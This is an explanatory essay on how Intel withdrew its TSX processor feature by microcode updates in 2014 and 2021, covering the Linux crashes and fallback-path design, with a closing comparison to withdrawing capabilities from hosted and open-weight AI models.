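# Intel's withdrawal of TSX by microcode update, and what it suggests for rolling back deployed AI features

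## What TSX does, what microcode is, and how AI models reach users

Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX) are instructions that Intel added to some of its processors in 2013. They speed up programs in which several threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, share the same data. In 2014 and again in 2021, Intel switched TSX off on chips that customers had already bought by issuing a microcode update, a patch to the low-level instructions inside the processor. Developers of AI models face a comparable task when they want to withdraw a capability from a released model.

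### Locks

Suppose a bank keeps its accounts in a table with one row per account, and row 12 holds a balance of 100 dollars. One thread wants to add 50 and another wants to subtract 20. Each has to read the balance, do the sum and write the result back. If both read 100 before either writes, the later write erases the earlier one, and the balance ends up as 150 or 80 instead of 130. A lock prevents this because a thread must acquire it before reading or changing the data, and every other thread that wants the lock must wait until the first one releases it.

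It is easiest for a programmer to put a single lock on the whole table. This is safe, but it makes threads wait unnecessarily. A thread updating row 12 has to wait for one updating row 4,000, even though neither can harm the other. De Gelas (2012), in *Making Sense of the Intel Haswell Transactional Synchronization eXtensions*, gives an older MySQL storage engine as a real example of such a table lock. He also describes a scientific-computing benchmark in which threads contended for a shared data structure. With 16 cores running, each core delivered only 60% of what a single core achieved alone.

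Programmers can instead give each row or region of the table its own lock. This takes more work and can cause deadlock, where one thread holds lock A and waits for B while another holds B and waits for A, so neither can proceed.

### Lock elision

With TSX, the programmer keeps the single simple lock and the processor skips it whenever skipping does no harm. The name for this is lock elision, and De Gelas traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Ravi Rajwar and James Goodman. It works in four steps:

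1. The thread starts a transaction. It checks that the lock is free but does not take it.
2. The thread does its work. The processor keeps the changes where no other thread can see them, and tracks which memory the thread has read and which it has written.
3. If nobody has interfered by the end, the processor commits the transaction, and all the changes become visible to other threads at once.
4. If somebody has interfered, the processor aborts the transaction. It discards the changes and restores the state from before the start. The thread then tries again or takes the lock and does the work the ordinary way.

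In its compiler guide, Intel (2022) calls this interference a conflict, which occurs when another processor reads a location that the transaction has written, or writes a location that the transaction has read or written. On these chips, the hardware tracks memory in 64-byte blocks called cache lines. Two short rows that are adjacent in memory can therefore cause a conflict even if each thread uses only its own row.

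Intel's *Coarse-grained Locks and Transactional Synchronization Explained* describes five operations on one table under one lock. Without TSX, the operations run one after another, but with it, three run almost as fast as if the program had no lock. The other two access the same entry, so they abort if they overlap, and one then waits for the other.

The check in the first step also protects transactions from threads that take the lock. When a transaction reads the lock, the processor adds the lock to the memory it monitors. Any thread that later acquires the lock has to write to it, and that write aborts every transaction in progress, so a transaction and a thread holding the lock never change the table at the same time.

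The speedup from TSX depends on the program, and one that seldom waits for locks has little to gain. Yoo, Hughes and colleagues (2013), in *Performance Evaluation of Intel Transactional Synchronization Extensions for High-Performance Computing*, tested a four-core chip from the first generation with TSX. Real scientific programs ran 1.41 times as fast on average with TSX, and network-heavy applications had 1.31 times the bandwidth. All four authors worked at Intel, and they chose programs in which threads share data heavily.

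### RTM, HLE and the fallback path

Intel gave programmers two ways to use lock elision. Restricted Transactional Memory (RTM) has explicit instructions: XBEGIN starts a transaction, XEND commits it and XABORT cancels it. In outline, an update to one row looks like this:

```
repeat up to 5 times:
    status = XBEGIN               # an abort jumps back to here
    if status is "started":
        if lock is taken: XABORT
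        update the row
        XEND                      # commit
        stop, the work is done
acquire the lock                  # fallback path
update the row
release the lock
```

The last three lines are the fallback path, which does the same job more slowly without a transaction. The limit of five attempts comes from Yoo and colleagues, who found that it gave the best overall performance on their hardware. Real code adds refinements, such as waiting for a busy lock to be released before retrying.

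RTM requires a fallback path because any transaction may abort at any time, often for reasons that have nothing to do with other threads. The first chips with TSX tracked transactions in a 32-kilobyte cache, so a transaction that accessed too much data would abort. Hardware interrupts also abort transactions, and certain instructions always do. Some of these causes recur on every attempt, so a program that only retried could loop forever. Intel's *TSX Fallback Paths* describes transactions as "best effort" and warns programmers that a retry loop alone is not enough. *Restricted Transactional Memory Overview*, a programming guide, says that programmers must always supply a fallback path and must test both paths.

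If they follow that rule, an abort only slows the program. Intel (2023) says that aborts "never cause functional failures and only affect performance". That holds only if each programmer's fallback code is correct, but ordinary use exercises that code constantly. When Yoo and colleagues ran a maze-routing benchmark called labyrinth, 87% of transactions aborted with a single thread and practically all of them with four. The program still finished because it could fall back on the lock. In another benchmark, ssca2, no more than 1% aborted.

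So a processor on which every transaction aborts still meets the specification. Intel (2021) relied on this in a white paper about a processor mode that forces all RTM transactions to abort. Intel expected applications to keep working, though sometimes more slowly, because their fallback paths were required and already in use.

The second interface, Hardware Lock Elision (HLE), requires less work from the programmer. The program keeps its ordinary lock instructions and adds a prefix to them, XACQUIRE where it acquires the lock and XRELEASE where it releases it. According to Intel (2022), a processor with HLE treats the XACQUIRE prefix as a hint to start a transaction without writing to the lock. If the transaction aborts, the processor reruns the same code and acquires the lock. The programmer does not need to write a separate fallback path because the original locking code serves as one.

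An older processor without HLE ignores the prefixes and takes the lock, so the same program runs on old and new machines. However, Intel noted in its announcement of TSX that RTM instructions raise an "undefined instruction" error on a processor without RTM, which normally stops the program. The fallback path doesn't help, because the program fails at XBEGIN, before any transaction has begun. A program that uses RTM must therefore first check whether the processor supports it.

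### Microcode, errata and CPUID

Microcode is low-level code that, according to Intel, "defines the processor's instruction set and behavior". Intel can revise it after a chip has left the factory. The revision does not alter the silicon, and a restart generally clears it, so the computer has to load it from its built-in firmware or operating system at each start. According to Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance*, each update generally contains all the earlier ones for the same chip. An update can add features, but it will generally not remove a capability if doing so could make running software misbehave, and Intel undertakes to announce most exceptions. Intel can therefore remove a feature by microcode update, but customers do not normally expect it to.

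An erratum is a documented design flaw that may make a processor depart from its published specification. Errata are common. Intel (2020) kept a public list of them for one family of server chips, the Xeon E3-1200 v3. It first issued the list in June 2013, and by August 2020 the numbering had reached 182, although Intel had deleted a few entries. Many errata are minor, such as a performance counter that miscounts, and many are marked "No Fix", meaning that Intel has no plan to correct the silicon. For some of the more serious ones, the computer's firmware can contain a workaround. Erratum 136, a flaw in TSX itself, led to the 2014 withdrawal. Cutress (2014), in *Intel Disables TSX Instructions*, found the response more remarkable than the flaw, because Intel disabled the whole feature, whereas a microcode update would normally provide a workaround.

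A program uses the CPUID instruction to identify the processor and find out which features it has. CPUID reports each feature as a bit, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and RTM and HLE have a bit each. In its processor manual, Intel tells programmers to check the relevant bit before using a feature. Programs needed this check for TSX from the start, because Intel introduced TSX in June 2013 with the processor generation code-named Haswell but left it out of some Haswell models. A microcode update can also change the bits. Operating systems often read them once at start-up and remember the result, which is one reason Intel recommends loading updates early, before any application runs.

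### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mainly of its weights. These are numbers, billions of them in a large model, which the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. To answer a request, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces the reply piece by piece. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes weights as encoding the system's knowledge and guiding how it turns input into output. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

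With a hosted model, the files stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests over a network and receive answers, but never hold the weights. Anthropic's Claude models reach the public this way. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the files, and anyone can download and run them. The developer can still attach conditions, and the OECD treats openness as a spectrum on which some models come with restrictive licences or little documentation. A licence limits what users may lawfully do with the files, but it does not remove copies they have already downloaded.

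The UK's AI safety institute estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can adapt open-weight models to their own needs, and can also remove the developer's safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes basing the decision to publish weights on demonstrated safety and the risks of each case.

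Users rarely interact with an AI model on its own. An airline that runs a customer-service assistant, for example, starts each conversation with a system prompt, a standing text that instructs the model, for instance, to discuss only flights and refunds. Separate programs called safeguard classifiers check the customer's requests or the model's answers and can block or redirect them. Tools let the model use other software to look up a booking or issue a refund. What the assistant can do depends on all of these together. Without those tools, the same model could explain the refund rules but could not issue a refund.

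The operator of a hosted product can change its system prompt, tools or classifiers without changing the model's weights, and the change takes effect with the next request. Someone who runs a downloaded model chooses these parts themselves and can leave out the classifiers.

Intel made TSX unavailable on processors it had already sold, without replacing them, and programs with a fallback path could keep running. Whether an AI developer can withdraw a capability from a deployed model in the same way depends on who controls the update channel, whether the capability can be separated from the rest of the system, and what alternatives its users have.

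## Removing the instructions: the 2014 withdrawal

In August 2014, fourteen months after the first Haswell chips went on sale, Intel disclosed a flaw in TSX and told journalists that it would disable the feature by microcode update. Cutress, drawing on the Tech Report and the analyst David Kanter, wrote that a software developer outside Intel, whom he did not name, had found the flaw through testing and that Intel had then confirmed it. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, traced the discovery in its newsletter to a diploma thesis at the National Technical University of Athens, which is consistent with his account.

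### The erratum and what Intel offered

Intel listed the flaw as erratum HSW136 for its Xeon E3-1200 v3 server chips and as HSD136 for desktop chips. Software using TSX could cause "unpredictable system behavior" under "a complex set of internal timing conditions and system events", which Intel did not specify. Cutress asked the company what the conditions and events were, and could not tell from the erratum whether the danger was a crash or a memory fault.

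The flaw affected all the Haswell processors then on the market. It also affected the Haswell-E and Haswell-EP chips that Intel was about to launch for high-end desktops and servers, and early Broadwell-Y chips, which Intel sold as Core M. Intel learned of the flaw too late to correct any of these chips before launch. Cutress compared the case, in which Intel issued no recall, with earlier Intel flaws such as the Pentium's division error of the 1990s, which the company had resolved with new silicon and sometimes a recall.

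Under Intel's plan, TSX would be off by default. Programmers could turn it back on in the firmware menu if their motherboard's maker had exposed the setting, but Intel supported this only for software development. It advised Xeon customers who needed TSX in production to wait for Haswell-EX, a large-server chip without the flaw. The Register's *Intel disables hot new TSX tech in early Broadwells and Haswells* put its arrival in early 2015. A corrected revision of one Core M chip came sooner, in November 2014.

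Owners could also decline the update. TechRadar's *Intel's Haswell processors hit by TSX bug* reported the Tech Report's view that developers had to choose between running with the flaw and looking for alternatives to TSX. One owner, who worked on the C library for the Linux distribution Debian, had bought a Core i7-4771 specifically to debug the library's TSX support. In the blog post *Intel about to disable TSX instructions?*, this developer considered buying a new processor early, or skipping microcode and firmware updates and hoping never to need another fix. Skipping was risky because microcode updates are cumulative, so an owner who refused this one would also have to refuse later fixes for other flaws.

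### What the update changed

Intel released the microcode on its download site in a package dated 13 September 2014, with new revisions for four groups of Haswell processors. Three of the four revisions were dated 3 July, so Intel had built them more than a month before the news came out. Chuck Ebbert, a contributor to the Linux kernel mailing list, looked for release notes and found none.

After the update, CPUID stopped reporting TSX and the processor treated TSX instructions as undefined, so a program that issued one would normally crash. Henrique de Moraes Holschuh, who maintained Debian's microcode package, raised the matter with the kernel developers on 18 September (Holschuh, 2014, *x86, microcode*). He had seen no earlier update that caused such crashes.

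The design worked for programs that started after the update. They checked CPUID, which reported no TSX, and used ordinary locks. The problems came from programs that had started before the update.

Most of those programs contained no TSX code of their own. Linux programs generally create threads and take locks through a shared library, libpthread, which belongs to the GNU C library (glibc). Version 2.19 could perform lock elision on a program's behalf if the distribution had built it that way. A program could therefore depend on TSX even if its author had never heard of the feature. In outline, the library did this:

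```
when the program starts:
    tsx_present = answer from CPUID    # asked once, then remembered

each time the program needs a lock:
    if tsx_present:
        XBEGIN ...                     # on abort, take the lock
    else:
        take the lock
```

The developers usually wrote that HLE had been removed, because they saw "hle" missing from Linux's list of processor features. But the instruction that failed, XBEGIN, belonged to RTM. When Fedora, another Linux distribution, ran into the problem, developers on the bug tracker of its sponsor, Red Hat, examined a crashed program and found that it had stopped at that instruction. Code that used only HLE's prefixes should have kept running.

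### How running programs crashed

The first public report came from Ubuntu, a distribution derived from Debian. Zhao (2014), in *[Feature] Intel new CPU microcode 20140913*, had asked Ubuntu to ship the new microcode, and a developer packaged it for the forthcoming version 14.10 on 17 September. Felix Geyer installed the package on a machine with a Core i5-4570 processor and asked Ubuntu to take it back, because "lots of processes die". His system log makes it possible to follow the failure:

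1. The machine starts with older microcode. Each program that uses libpthread asks CPUID about TSX, learns that it is present, and remembers the answer.
2. About 43.6 seconds after start-up, the kernel loads the new microcode on the first processor core. CPUID would now give a different answer, but running programs do not ask again.
3. A program needs a lock. The library consults the remembered answer and issues XBEGIN.
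4. The processor raises an invalid-instruction fault, and the kernel ends the program.

The first crash in the log came about a millisecond after the update to the first core. Two milliseconds later, the same fault hit systemd, the program that starts and supervises the others. The login manager and the message service that programs use to communicate also crashed. Holschuh warned that the update would crash every running process that used libpthread 2.19. Ubuntu deleted the new microcode file from its package the same day, less than four and a half hours after the timestamp on the first version.

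At Holschuh's request, Geyer then loaded the same microcode at different times. Two of his tests used the initramfs, a small temporary file system that Linux unpacks during startup.

| When the microcode loaded | Seconds after the kernel started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before the kernel recorded the processor's features | 0.0 | No crashes |
| From the initramfs, before ordinary services started | 2.7 | No crashes |
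| On the running system | 43.6 | Programs using libpthread crashed |

An earlier microcode release, which left TSX in place, had loaded on a running system without trouble. Together, these results show that neither the new microcode nor late loading caused the crashes on its own. The crashes happened only when the update removed TSX after running programs had already detected it.

On Ubuntu, a restart fixed the problem, but on Fedora it did not. On 26 September, nine days after Geyer's report, Poyarekar (2014), in *Intel microcode update and glibc HLE*, told the C library's developers that Haswell machines running Fedora no longer started at all. In every start-up, Fedora loaded the microcode slightly too late, after systemd had checked for TSX, and systemd crashed the next time it used a lock. Arch Linux's *Late firmware loading causes freezes when instructions are being disabled* records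 the same sequence on a third distribution. The erratum caused harm only in a rare combination of events, whereas the update stopped the machine every time it was loaded at the wrong moment.

### Early or late loading

The kernel developers agreed quickly on the cause but argued for a week about the remedy. Andy Lutomirski proposed that the kernel refuse this one update once programs were running, since only one update had ever behaved this way. Ebbert replied that all future updates for the same processors would have the same problem. But Holschuh said the danger was in switching TSX off, so a machine that already had it off could take later updates safely. He also expected other updates of this kind and thought distributions could react faster than the kernel.

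Holschuh's first idea was to have the kernel remove TSX from its list of processor features on the affected chips, so that programs would not use it. This failed because libpthread did not read the kernel's list. It queried the processor directly with CPUID, and the kernel had no known way to change the result.

He then announced that Debian would stop loading microcode outside early start-up, and called any other method "a developer thing". Borislav Petkov, who handled microcode in the kernel, objected that some long-running machines cannot restart, so their owners need to update them while they run. Such updates matter because they can also fix security flaws. But a machine that has run for months has many programs relying on earlier CPUID results, so this update would have done the most damage there.

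Holschuh also sketched a trial run, in which the kernel would take a few cores out of service, update them, check the result and only then update the rest. The caution was necessary because "we cannot roll-back a microcode update in the general case". He thought the procedure too complicated to be worth building. Petkov thought it dangerous as well, because different cores would run different microcode. Holschuh answered that this already happened briefly during every late update, apparently without harm.

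Switching TSX back on immediately after the update would not have helped either. On some processors an update to one core also changes its neighbours, and a program on a neighbouring core could issue a TSX instruction while the feature was briefly off.

By 23 September Petkov did not see "a way around rebooting" if an update hides something that software may be using. Holschuh agreed but did not want the kernel to force a restart, because that would also destroy unsaved work in programs that the crashes would have spared. They were converging on installing the microcode file, telling the user to restart, and letting the update take effect at the next start-up.

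The older kernels 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, which several distributions still supported, could not load microcode early, and neither man was keen to add that ability. These kernels could load it from the initramfs as one of the first tasks, but by then they would have recorded that TSX was present. Holschuh wanted the kernel to correct that record after the update.

The developers also could not determine what would happen on machines whose owners had turned TSX back on. A later microcode update might keep that setting or turn TSX off again, which on a running system would cause the same crashes. Lutomirski asked Intel to document the controls, but the thread ended without an answer.

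Debian made early loading mandatory for all automatic microcode updates. Administrators could still start a late update by hand, but they would get a warning. Petkov had argued for warning only the owners of affected machines, but Holschuh preferred a general rule. Geyer had caught the problem before it reached most Ubuntu and Debian users, which Holschuh called "a close call". Fedora also moved to early loading, after a developer checked that it worked when a computer woke from sleep or hibernation.

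### Blocking TSX in the library

The other remedy was to stop the library from using TSX. Holschuh asked Debian to add to glibc a blacklist of processor models on which the library would never attempt lock elision. In *Bug#762195*, Carlos O'Donell (2014) asked why Debian should not "call it a hardware problem" and leave users to update their microcode, and pointed out that Debian could also build the library without lock elision. Holschuh preferred the blacklist because the next Debian release would remain in use for a long time.

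Debian had good reasons not to rely on microcode alone. *Bug#762195* (2014) notes that Debian kept Intel's microcode in a separate section called non-free, so users who had not enabled that section would not receive the update. Their processors still had the flaw and reported TSX as present. A blacklist in glibc protected these users from the erratum and everyone else from crashes during the update. Debian's glibc maintainers accepted the patch in October 2014, at about the time the new microcode entered Debian's development version.

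For its long-term release, 14.04, Ubuntu instead declined to ship the September microcode but, according to Ubuntu's *hardware-assisted lock elision hazardous on x86*, added the library fix.

Fedora rebuilt glibc with lock elision turned off, but TSX was harder to remove from software than developers had assumed. Hans de Goede installed the rebuilt library and his machine still crashed. O'Donell then discovered that the code for read-write locks, which let many threads read at once but only one write, used TSX whenever the processor offered it, regardless of the build option meant to control lock elision. A second rebuild fixed this.

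De Goede's tests also showed why Fedora kept both early loading and the corrected library. His machine worked with early loading, but the crashes returned when he started an older kernel, and the corrected library stopped them. Users do not install every update, and a machine that received the new microcode without the new kernel could fail to start. Another developer later suggested undoing the library change because early loading had made it unnecessary. The reply was that a future microcode update might turn TSX on again with slightly different behaviour, and Fedora would then have to repair old systems in a hurry.

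A drawback of the blacklist was that it identified processors by model, regardless of their microcode. According to Debian (2015), a processor would stay blocked even after a microcode update repaired TSX, and processors that shared an identification code had to stay on the list together. The same message proposed reversing the approach, so that Debian's stable release would allow lock elision only on the latest revision of Haswell-EX and on Broadwell-DE, a small-server chip. This would have blocked lock elision by default on every other processor, including sound ones.

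Programmers outside the distributions had no simple test either. A user asked on the Intel Communities forum, in *Are any chips available with fix for hsw136?*, how to tell whether a processor had TSX without the flaw. Checking the CPUID bit was not enough, because it read 1 both on a corrected chip and on a flawed chip whose owner had never installed the update.

### Why the fallback path did not help

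The library used the ordinary lock if the processor lacked TSX or if a transaction aborted. Both routes still worked after the update, but a program that was already running could reach neither. It relied on the saved result of its earlier check for TSX, so it kept trying to start transactions, and XBEGIN now raised a fault instead of aborting.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a condition and acts on the result later, when the condition may no longer hold. It is usually a mistake in the program, but here the library's developers had followed Intel's instructions by checking CPUID before using TSX. They had little reason to check again, because processors did not normally lose features while running.

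Withdrawing an interface can therefore break software that was written to work without it. The fallback path protects a program only if the program can still detect that it needs it. A restart forces every program to check again, but this interrupts all of them. In later withdrawals, Intel mostly avoided the problem by leaving XBEGIN valid and making every transaction abort.

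## Keeping the instructions but making every transaction fail: 2018 to 2021

Intel's Skylake processors, which went on sale in 2015, had a TSX flaw of their own. Intel worked around it with microcode in October 2018. In June 2021 it switched TSX off on most of the affected models, this time by making every transaction abort.

### The memory-ordering flaw

A processor sometimes reorders a program's reads and writes to avoid waiting for slow ones, but it must follow rules about the order in which other threads see the results. Suppose one thread of the bank's program writes a new balance to row 12 and then sets a marker to show that the row is up to date. Any thread that sees the marker should also see the new balance. If the processor breaks the rules, a thread may see the marker but read the old balance, and it will then calculate with the wrong number without raising an error. Transactions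 add the stricter requirement that all their changes become visible at once.

Intel called the Skylake flaw a "memory ordering issue" but did not specify in its public erratum which reads and writes could go wrong. In an errata list for its high-end Core X desktop chips, Intel (2020) warned that the system could behave unpredictably under complex conditions. It had seen this only in synthetic tests and knew of no commercial software that triggered it. Intel added the entry to that list in December 2019, more than a year after issuing the workaround.

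### The partial measures of October 2018

Intel described its first response in a white paper issued in October 2018 and revised several times, most recently in June 2021. The 2018 microcode disabled HLE entirely, so programs that used its prefixes went back to taking their locks. RTM stayed available to ordinary programs, but all RTM transactions aborted in SGX (Software Guard Extensions) mode and System Management Mode (SMM). In SGX mode, a program runs in a protected region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. In SMM, the computer's firmware runs hidden from the operating system.

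Keeping RTM working everywhere else made one performance counter per thread unreliable. These counters record events such as cache misses so that programmers can find out why a program is slow. The chips normally had four general-purpose counters for each thread. Zijlstra (2019), in *perf/x86/intel*, a patch for the Linux kernel, explained that the new microcode overwrote the fourth counter whenever a TSX instruction ran. Intel advised developers of measurement tools to split any group of four measurements so that no group needed more than three counters.

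The microcode also included a switch that freed the fourth counter by making every RTM transaction abort. By default, Linux turned the switch on while someone was using that counter to measure a program with TSX or the whole system, and turned it off afterwards. Intel warned that programs using TSX might run at varying speeds as a result. Administrators could prevent this by forbidding the switch, which left them with three counters. So from 2019, all of a program's transactions could abort for periods on an ordinary Linux machine while CPUID still reported TSX as present, a state that the 2021 update made permanent.

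### The June 2021 update

Intel released the update on 8 June 2021 in a regular package called Intel Platform Update 2021.1 (Mott, *Intel Disables TSX for More CPUs via Microcode Updates*, 2021). On the chips it covered, XBEGIN now aborts immediately with a status code of zero (Red Hat, *Intel June 2021 Microcode Update*, 2021). After an ordinary abort, the status code can include a flag suggesting that a retry may succeed. Zero contains no such flag, so a library that checks for it takes the lock after one failed attempt. A simpler program that always tries five times makes five useless attempts before taking the lock, but both produce the right result.

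Intel added a CPUID bit named RTM_ALWAYS_ABORT, which reads 1 when the microcode is forcing transactions to abort. The older bits for RTM and HLE still read 1 by default, so a program written before 2021 still detects TSX, tries it, and falls back to locks. An operating system that recognises the new bit can clear the two old ones so that programs detect no TSX and use locks from the start.

Gupta (2021), an Intel engineer, did this for Linux in *TSX force abort*, with patches that check for the new bit when the kernel starts and then clear the old ones, so that software does not try to use TSX. The patches also removed the restriction on the fourth performance counter, which had become reliable again. Cooper (2021), in *x86/tsx*, made similar changes to Xen, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine. Cooper wrote that hiding the bits would recover performance, since a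 transaction that is bound to fail still takes a little time.

Intel also left a way to turn RTM back on for software development. It calls this mode unsupported, warns against using it in production, and suggests that operating system makers may not want to offer it to users. Cooper pointed out that the new microcode no longer contains the 2018 workaround, so anyone who turns TSX back on is exposed to the memory-ordering flaw. Xen still lets administrators turn TSX back on at their own risk.

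The development mode also resets RTM_ALWAYS_ABORT to 0, the same value software would see on a machine that had never received the update. Software that reads only this bit cannot distinguish the two cases, so Cooper's code also checks whether the development mode is on.

### Why running programs could continue

In 2014, programs crashed because they had checked for TSX before the update and then issued an instruction that no longer existed. A program in the same position in 2021 also relies on an outdated CPUID result, but its XBEGIN still works as Intel specified. The processor jumps to the program's abort handler, which takes the lock, so the program keeps working without having to detect the change.

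| | 2014: instructions removed | 2021: every transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Result of XBEGIN | Illegal-instruction fault | Immediate abort |
| Program that checked for TSX before the update | Normally crashes | Takes its fallback path |
| Program that starts after the update | Sees no TSX and uses locks | Uses locks, after failed attempts if the old CPUID bits are still set |
| What running programs lose | Unsaved work, and the service they provide | Any speed that TSX gave them |

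The 2021 method depended on correct fallback code, but ordinary aborts had triggered that code for years, so a serious bug in it would probably have been found already.

The remaining drawback is the loss of speed. Intel said only that workloads which had benefited from TSX "might experience a change in performance". Slashdot's *Intel To Disable TSX By Default On More CPUs With New Microcode* (2021) quotes the news site Phoronix, which cited Intel's past figures of about 40% faster in specific workloads and four to five times faster in database benchmarks. Those gains were in favourable cases, so they are the upper end of what a user could lose. Mott thought the average person was unlikely to notice. One reader commented below Mott's article that Intel had sold TSX as a feature of its more expensive chips and was now switching off something customers had paid for.

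Owners could keep TSX by refusing the update, but it also contained other fixes. For most of the chips that lost TSX, Red Hat lists a fix for a security flaw alongside the change, though it rated the flaw low in severity.

### Which chips lost TSX

Intel's white paper is inconsistent about which chips the June 2021 update covered. The text names sixth- to eighth-generation Core i5 and i7 chips and the Xeon E3 v5 and v6, which are for small servers and workstations. A table also includes the first generation of Xeon Scalable, Intel's main server line, and the related Xeon D.

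The table is almost certainly wrong about the servers. In a support article last reviewed in October 2024, Intel lists the Core, Pentium and Xeon E3 chips but neither Xeon Scalable nor Xeon D. Red Hat went through the update model by model and marked the loss of TSX on desktop and laptop chips but not on Skylake servers. Cooper wrote that Skylake servers kept the earlier workaround and still supported TSX. The table in the white paper has exactly the same rows as one Intel drew up for the 2018 measures, which did apply to servers, so Intel probably copied the earlier table without removing the server row.

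The text omits some ninth-generation desktop chips that also lost TSX, such as the Core i9-9900K. Intel sold the Skylake Core X chips for desktops too, but they kept TSX because they share the server design.

Intel then extended the withdrawal to later revisions of its Whiskey Lake, Amber Lake and Comet Lake laptop processors, along with ninth-generation Coffee Lake H chips and some Xeon E models. Intel described this change in a separate white paper. It assigned the change to Platform Update 2021.2, and Linux developers date the microcode to February 2022.

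Lu's (2022) patch for the GNU C library, *x86*, used Intel's support article as a list of processors on which the library should avoid TSX. Like Debian's 2014 blacklist, this list of models also protects machines that never install the new microcode.

### Correctness flaw or security flaw

News coverage in 2021 could have led many readers to conclude that Intel had withdrawn TSX to close a security hole. Mott's article opened by saying that Intel users would "soon trade performance for security once again", and then attributed the update to the memory-ordering flaw. Phoronix, as Slashdot quoted it, introduced the news with a short history of TSX's security problems, including TSX Asynchronous Abort (TAA).

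TAA is a different flaw, which Intel disclosed in 2019. Processors save time by running some instructions early, even though the results may not be needed. According to *TSX Async Abort*, a page in the Linux kernel's documentation, a read may receive stale data from the processor's internal buffers while an abort is pending. The processor later discards the result, but the work can leave traces from which an attacker may infer the data. Intel warned that the data could belong to another thread running on the same core. In its security advisory, Intel thanked researchers at the Dutch university VU Amsterdam and the German research centre CISPA, who had coordinated the disclosure with the company.

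TAA can therefore leak secrets but leaves the program's own results correct, whereas the memory-ordering flaw can corrupt results. The evidence that the June 2021 update addressed the memory-ordering flaw is strong:

- Intel announced the update in its white paper on that flaw, and gave memory-ordering errors as the danger of turning RTM back on.
- Gupta, writing from inside Intel, described the chips as ones that the memory-ordering issue had affected.
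- Red Hat placed the change under functional issues, separately from the security issues that the same microcode fixed.

The confusion is understandable, because switching TSX off is also a standard defence against TAA, and Red Hat linked to Intel's guidance on TAA. For the second group of chips, TAA does seem to have been the main concern. Intel noted that the change did not affect their performance counters, so these chips had apparently never needed the 2018 workaround. Gupta (2022), in *x86/tsx*, warned that turning TSX back on in these chips could expose a system to TAA, because the usual defence, clearing the processor's buffers, might no longer work with the new microcode. Linux therefore turns off the development mode on these chips at every boot, even if the administrator has requested it. Gupta was open to revisiting this if somebody found a good use for the mode.

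Intel had documented the memory-ordering flaw almost three years before it withdrew TSX. The white paper's revision history begins in October 2018, although Mott took it to suggest that Intel had known since June of that year. Another of Mott's readers asked why Intel would switch TSX off in 2021 if the 2018 microcode had fixed the problem. Intel did not explain this in the white paper. One visible benefit was that everyone who measured performance got the fourth counter back, while the smaller number of people who used TSX lost the use of it. Transactions had mostly worked during those years, so users had far more time to prepare than in 2014. But as far as the white paper's summary of changes shows, Intel had not told them in earlier revisions that a full withdrawal was coming.

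### TSX today

Intel has dropped TSX from its newer desktop and laptop processors but still includes it in Xeon server chips. Sapphire Rapids, a Xeon generation from January 2023, added TSX instructions that let a program pause the tracking of its reads during a transaction, which can reduce aborts. Intel has not brought back HLE, which its manual lists as removed from products released since 2019.

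Whether a program can use TSX on those servers also depends on the operating system. In response to TAA, Linux developers added a setting with three values (on, off and auto). Hocko explained in *x86/tsx* that they made "off" the default, even for chips that seemed safe, because few programs used TSX and, given its history, researchers might find more side-channel attacks. Hocko acknowledged that some workloads benefited from TSX and that a kernel update could slow them noticeably, so each Linux distribution could choose its own value.

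SUSE, which sells a Linux distribution, kept TSX on. In November 2025 its developer Nikolay Borisov proposed changing the kernel's default to "auto", which enables TSX only on chips without the TAA flaw (Borisov 2025, *x86/tsx*). In the discussion of the proposal, the kernel maintainer Dave Hansen called TSX "far less scary than it once was". He also thought having it off by default had not really slowed anyone down.

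The kernel developers accepted the change in January 2026 for Linux 7.0. Borisov (2026) noted in the merged version of *x86/tsx* that nobody had reported a new TSX vulnerability since TAA, and that several generations of Xeon, up to Granite Rapids, were not affected by TAA. He also wrote that some SUSE customers had come to rely on TSX over the previous six years. This is compatible with Hansen's remark, because most users never missed the feature but a few had built on it. The new default does not restore TSX on the chips that lost it in 2021, and people who build a kernel from an existing configuration file keep their old setting.

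### What made the withdrawal work

Intel could withdraw TSX in 2021 without breaking the programs that used it because those programs had a fallback. Intel could also update chips it had already sold, disable TSX without disabling the rest of the processor, and announce the change in a form that software could read.

Intel depended on other companies to deliver the microcode, and the update reached many machines but not all. Red Hat packaged it for ten versions of its operating system but held it back by default on some Skylake chips because earlier revisions had caused hangs.

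Intel could separate TSX from other features more easily when withdrawing it fully than when withdrawing it partially. TSX has its own instructions, and Intel could disable HLE while keeping RTM, or block RTM only in SGX and SMM. But keeping RTM working despite the flaw required a performance counter unrelated to transactions, which became available again once Intel gave up on RTM.

The fallback did the most to prevent crashes, because forced aborts, unlike the 2014 update, let programs that were already running reach it.

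Announcing the change through the new RTM_ALWAYS_ABORT bit mattered mainly for speed. A program that never reads the bit still gets correct results, and an operating system can use the bit to help the program avoid failed transactions.

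## Who controls the update channel

To withdraw a feature, a maker has to update every copy in use. Intel only partly managed this with TSX. AI developers' control over updates ranges from complete, when every copy is on their own servers, to none.

### The microcode delivery chain

Intel writes each microcode update and signs it cryptographically. A processor rejects any update without a valid signature, so a board maker, software company or owner cannot edit one to keep its security fixes and leave out the withdrawal of TSX.

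Intel's microcode update reaches most machines through other companies. Motherboard and computer makers build it into their firmware, and operating system makers such as Microsoft and Red Hat include it in their own update packages. The machine's owner or administrator then installs the firmware or operating system update, and the machine reloads the patch at every start.

A withdrawal can stall at any of these stages. A distributor can hold an update back, as Ubuntu did in 2014 and Red Hat did for some chips in 2021. A board maker that no longer supports an old product may never issue new firmware for it. An owner can also restore TSX by removing the update from the operating system and restarting, unless the firmware contains the update too. In that case, the operating system cannot undo the change, because systems such as Linux normally load microcode only when it is newer than the version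 already running.

Intel cannot make an owner install anything, but because updates are cumulative, refusing one becomes more costly with every flaw that Intel fixes afterwards.

Intel had full control over what a microcode update contained but little control over whether and when it reached a particular processor. A company that runs its product on its own servers controls both the content and the delivery of its updates, so the two are easy to confuse. But several common ways of deploying an AI model split them between different parties.

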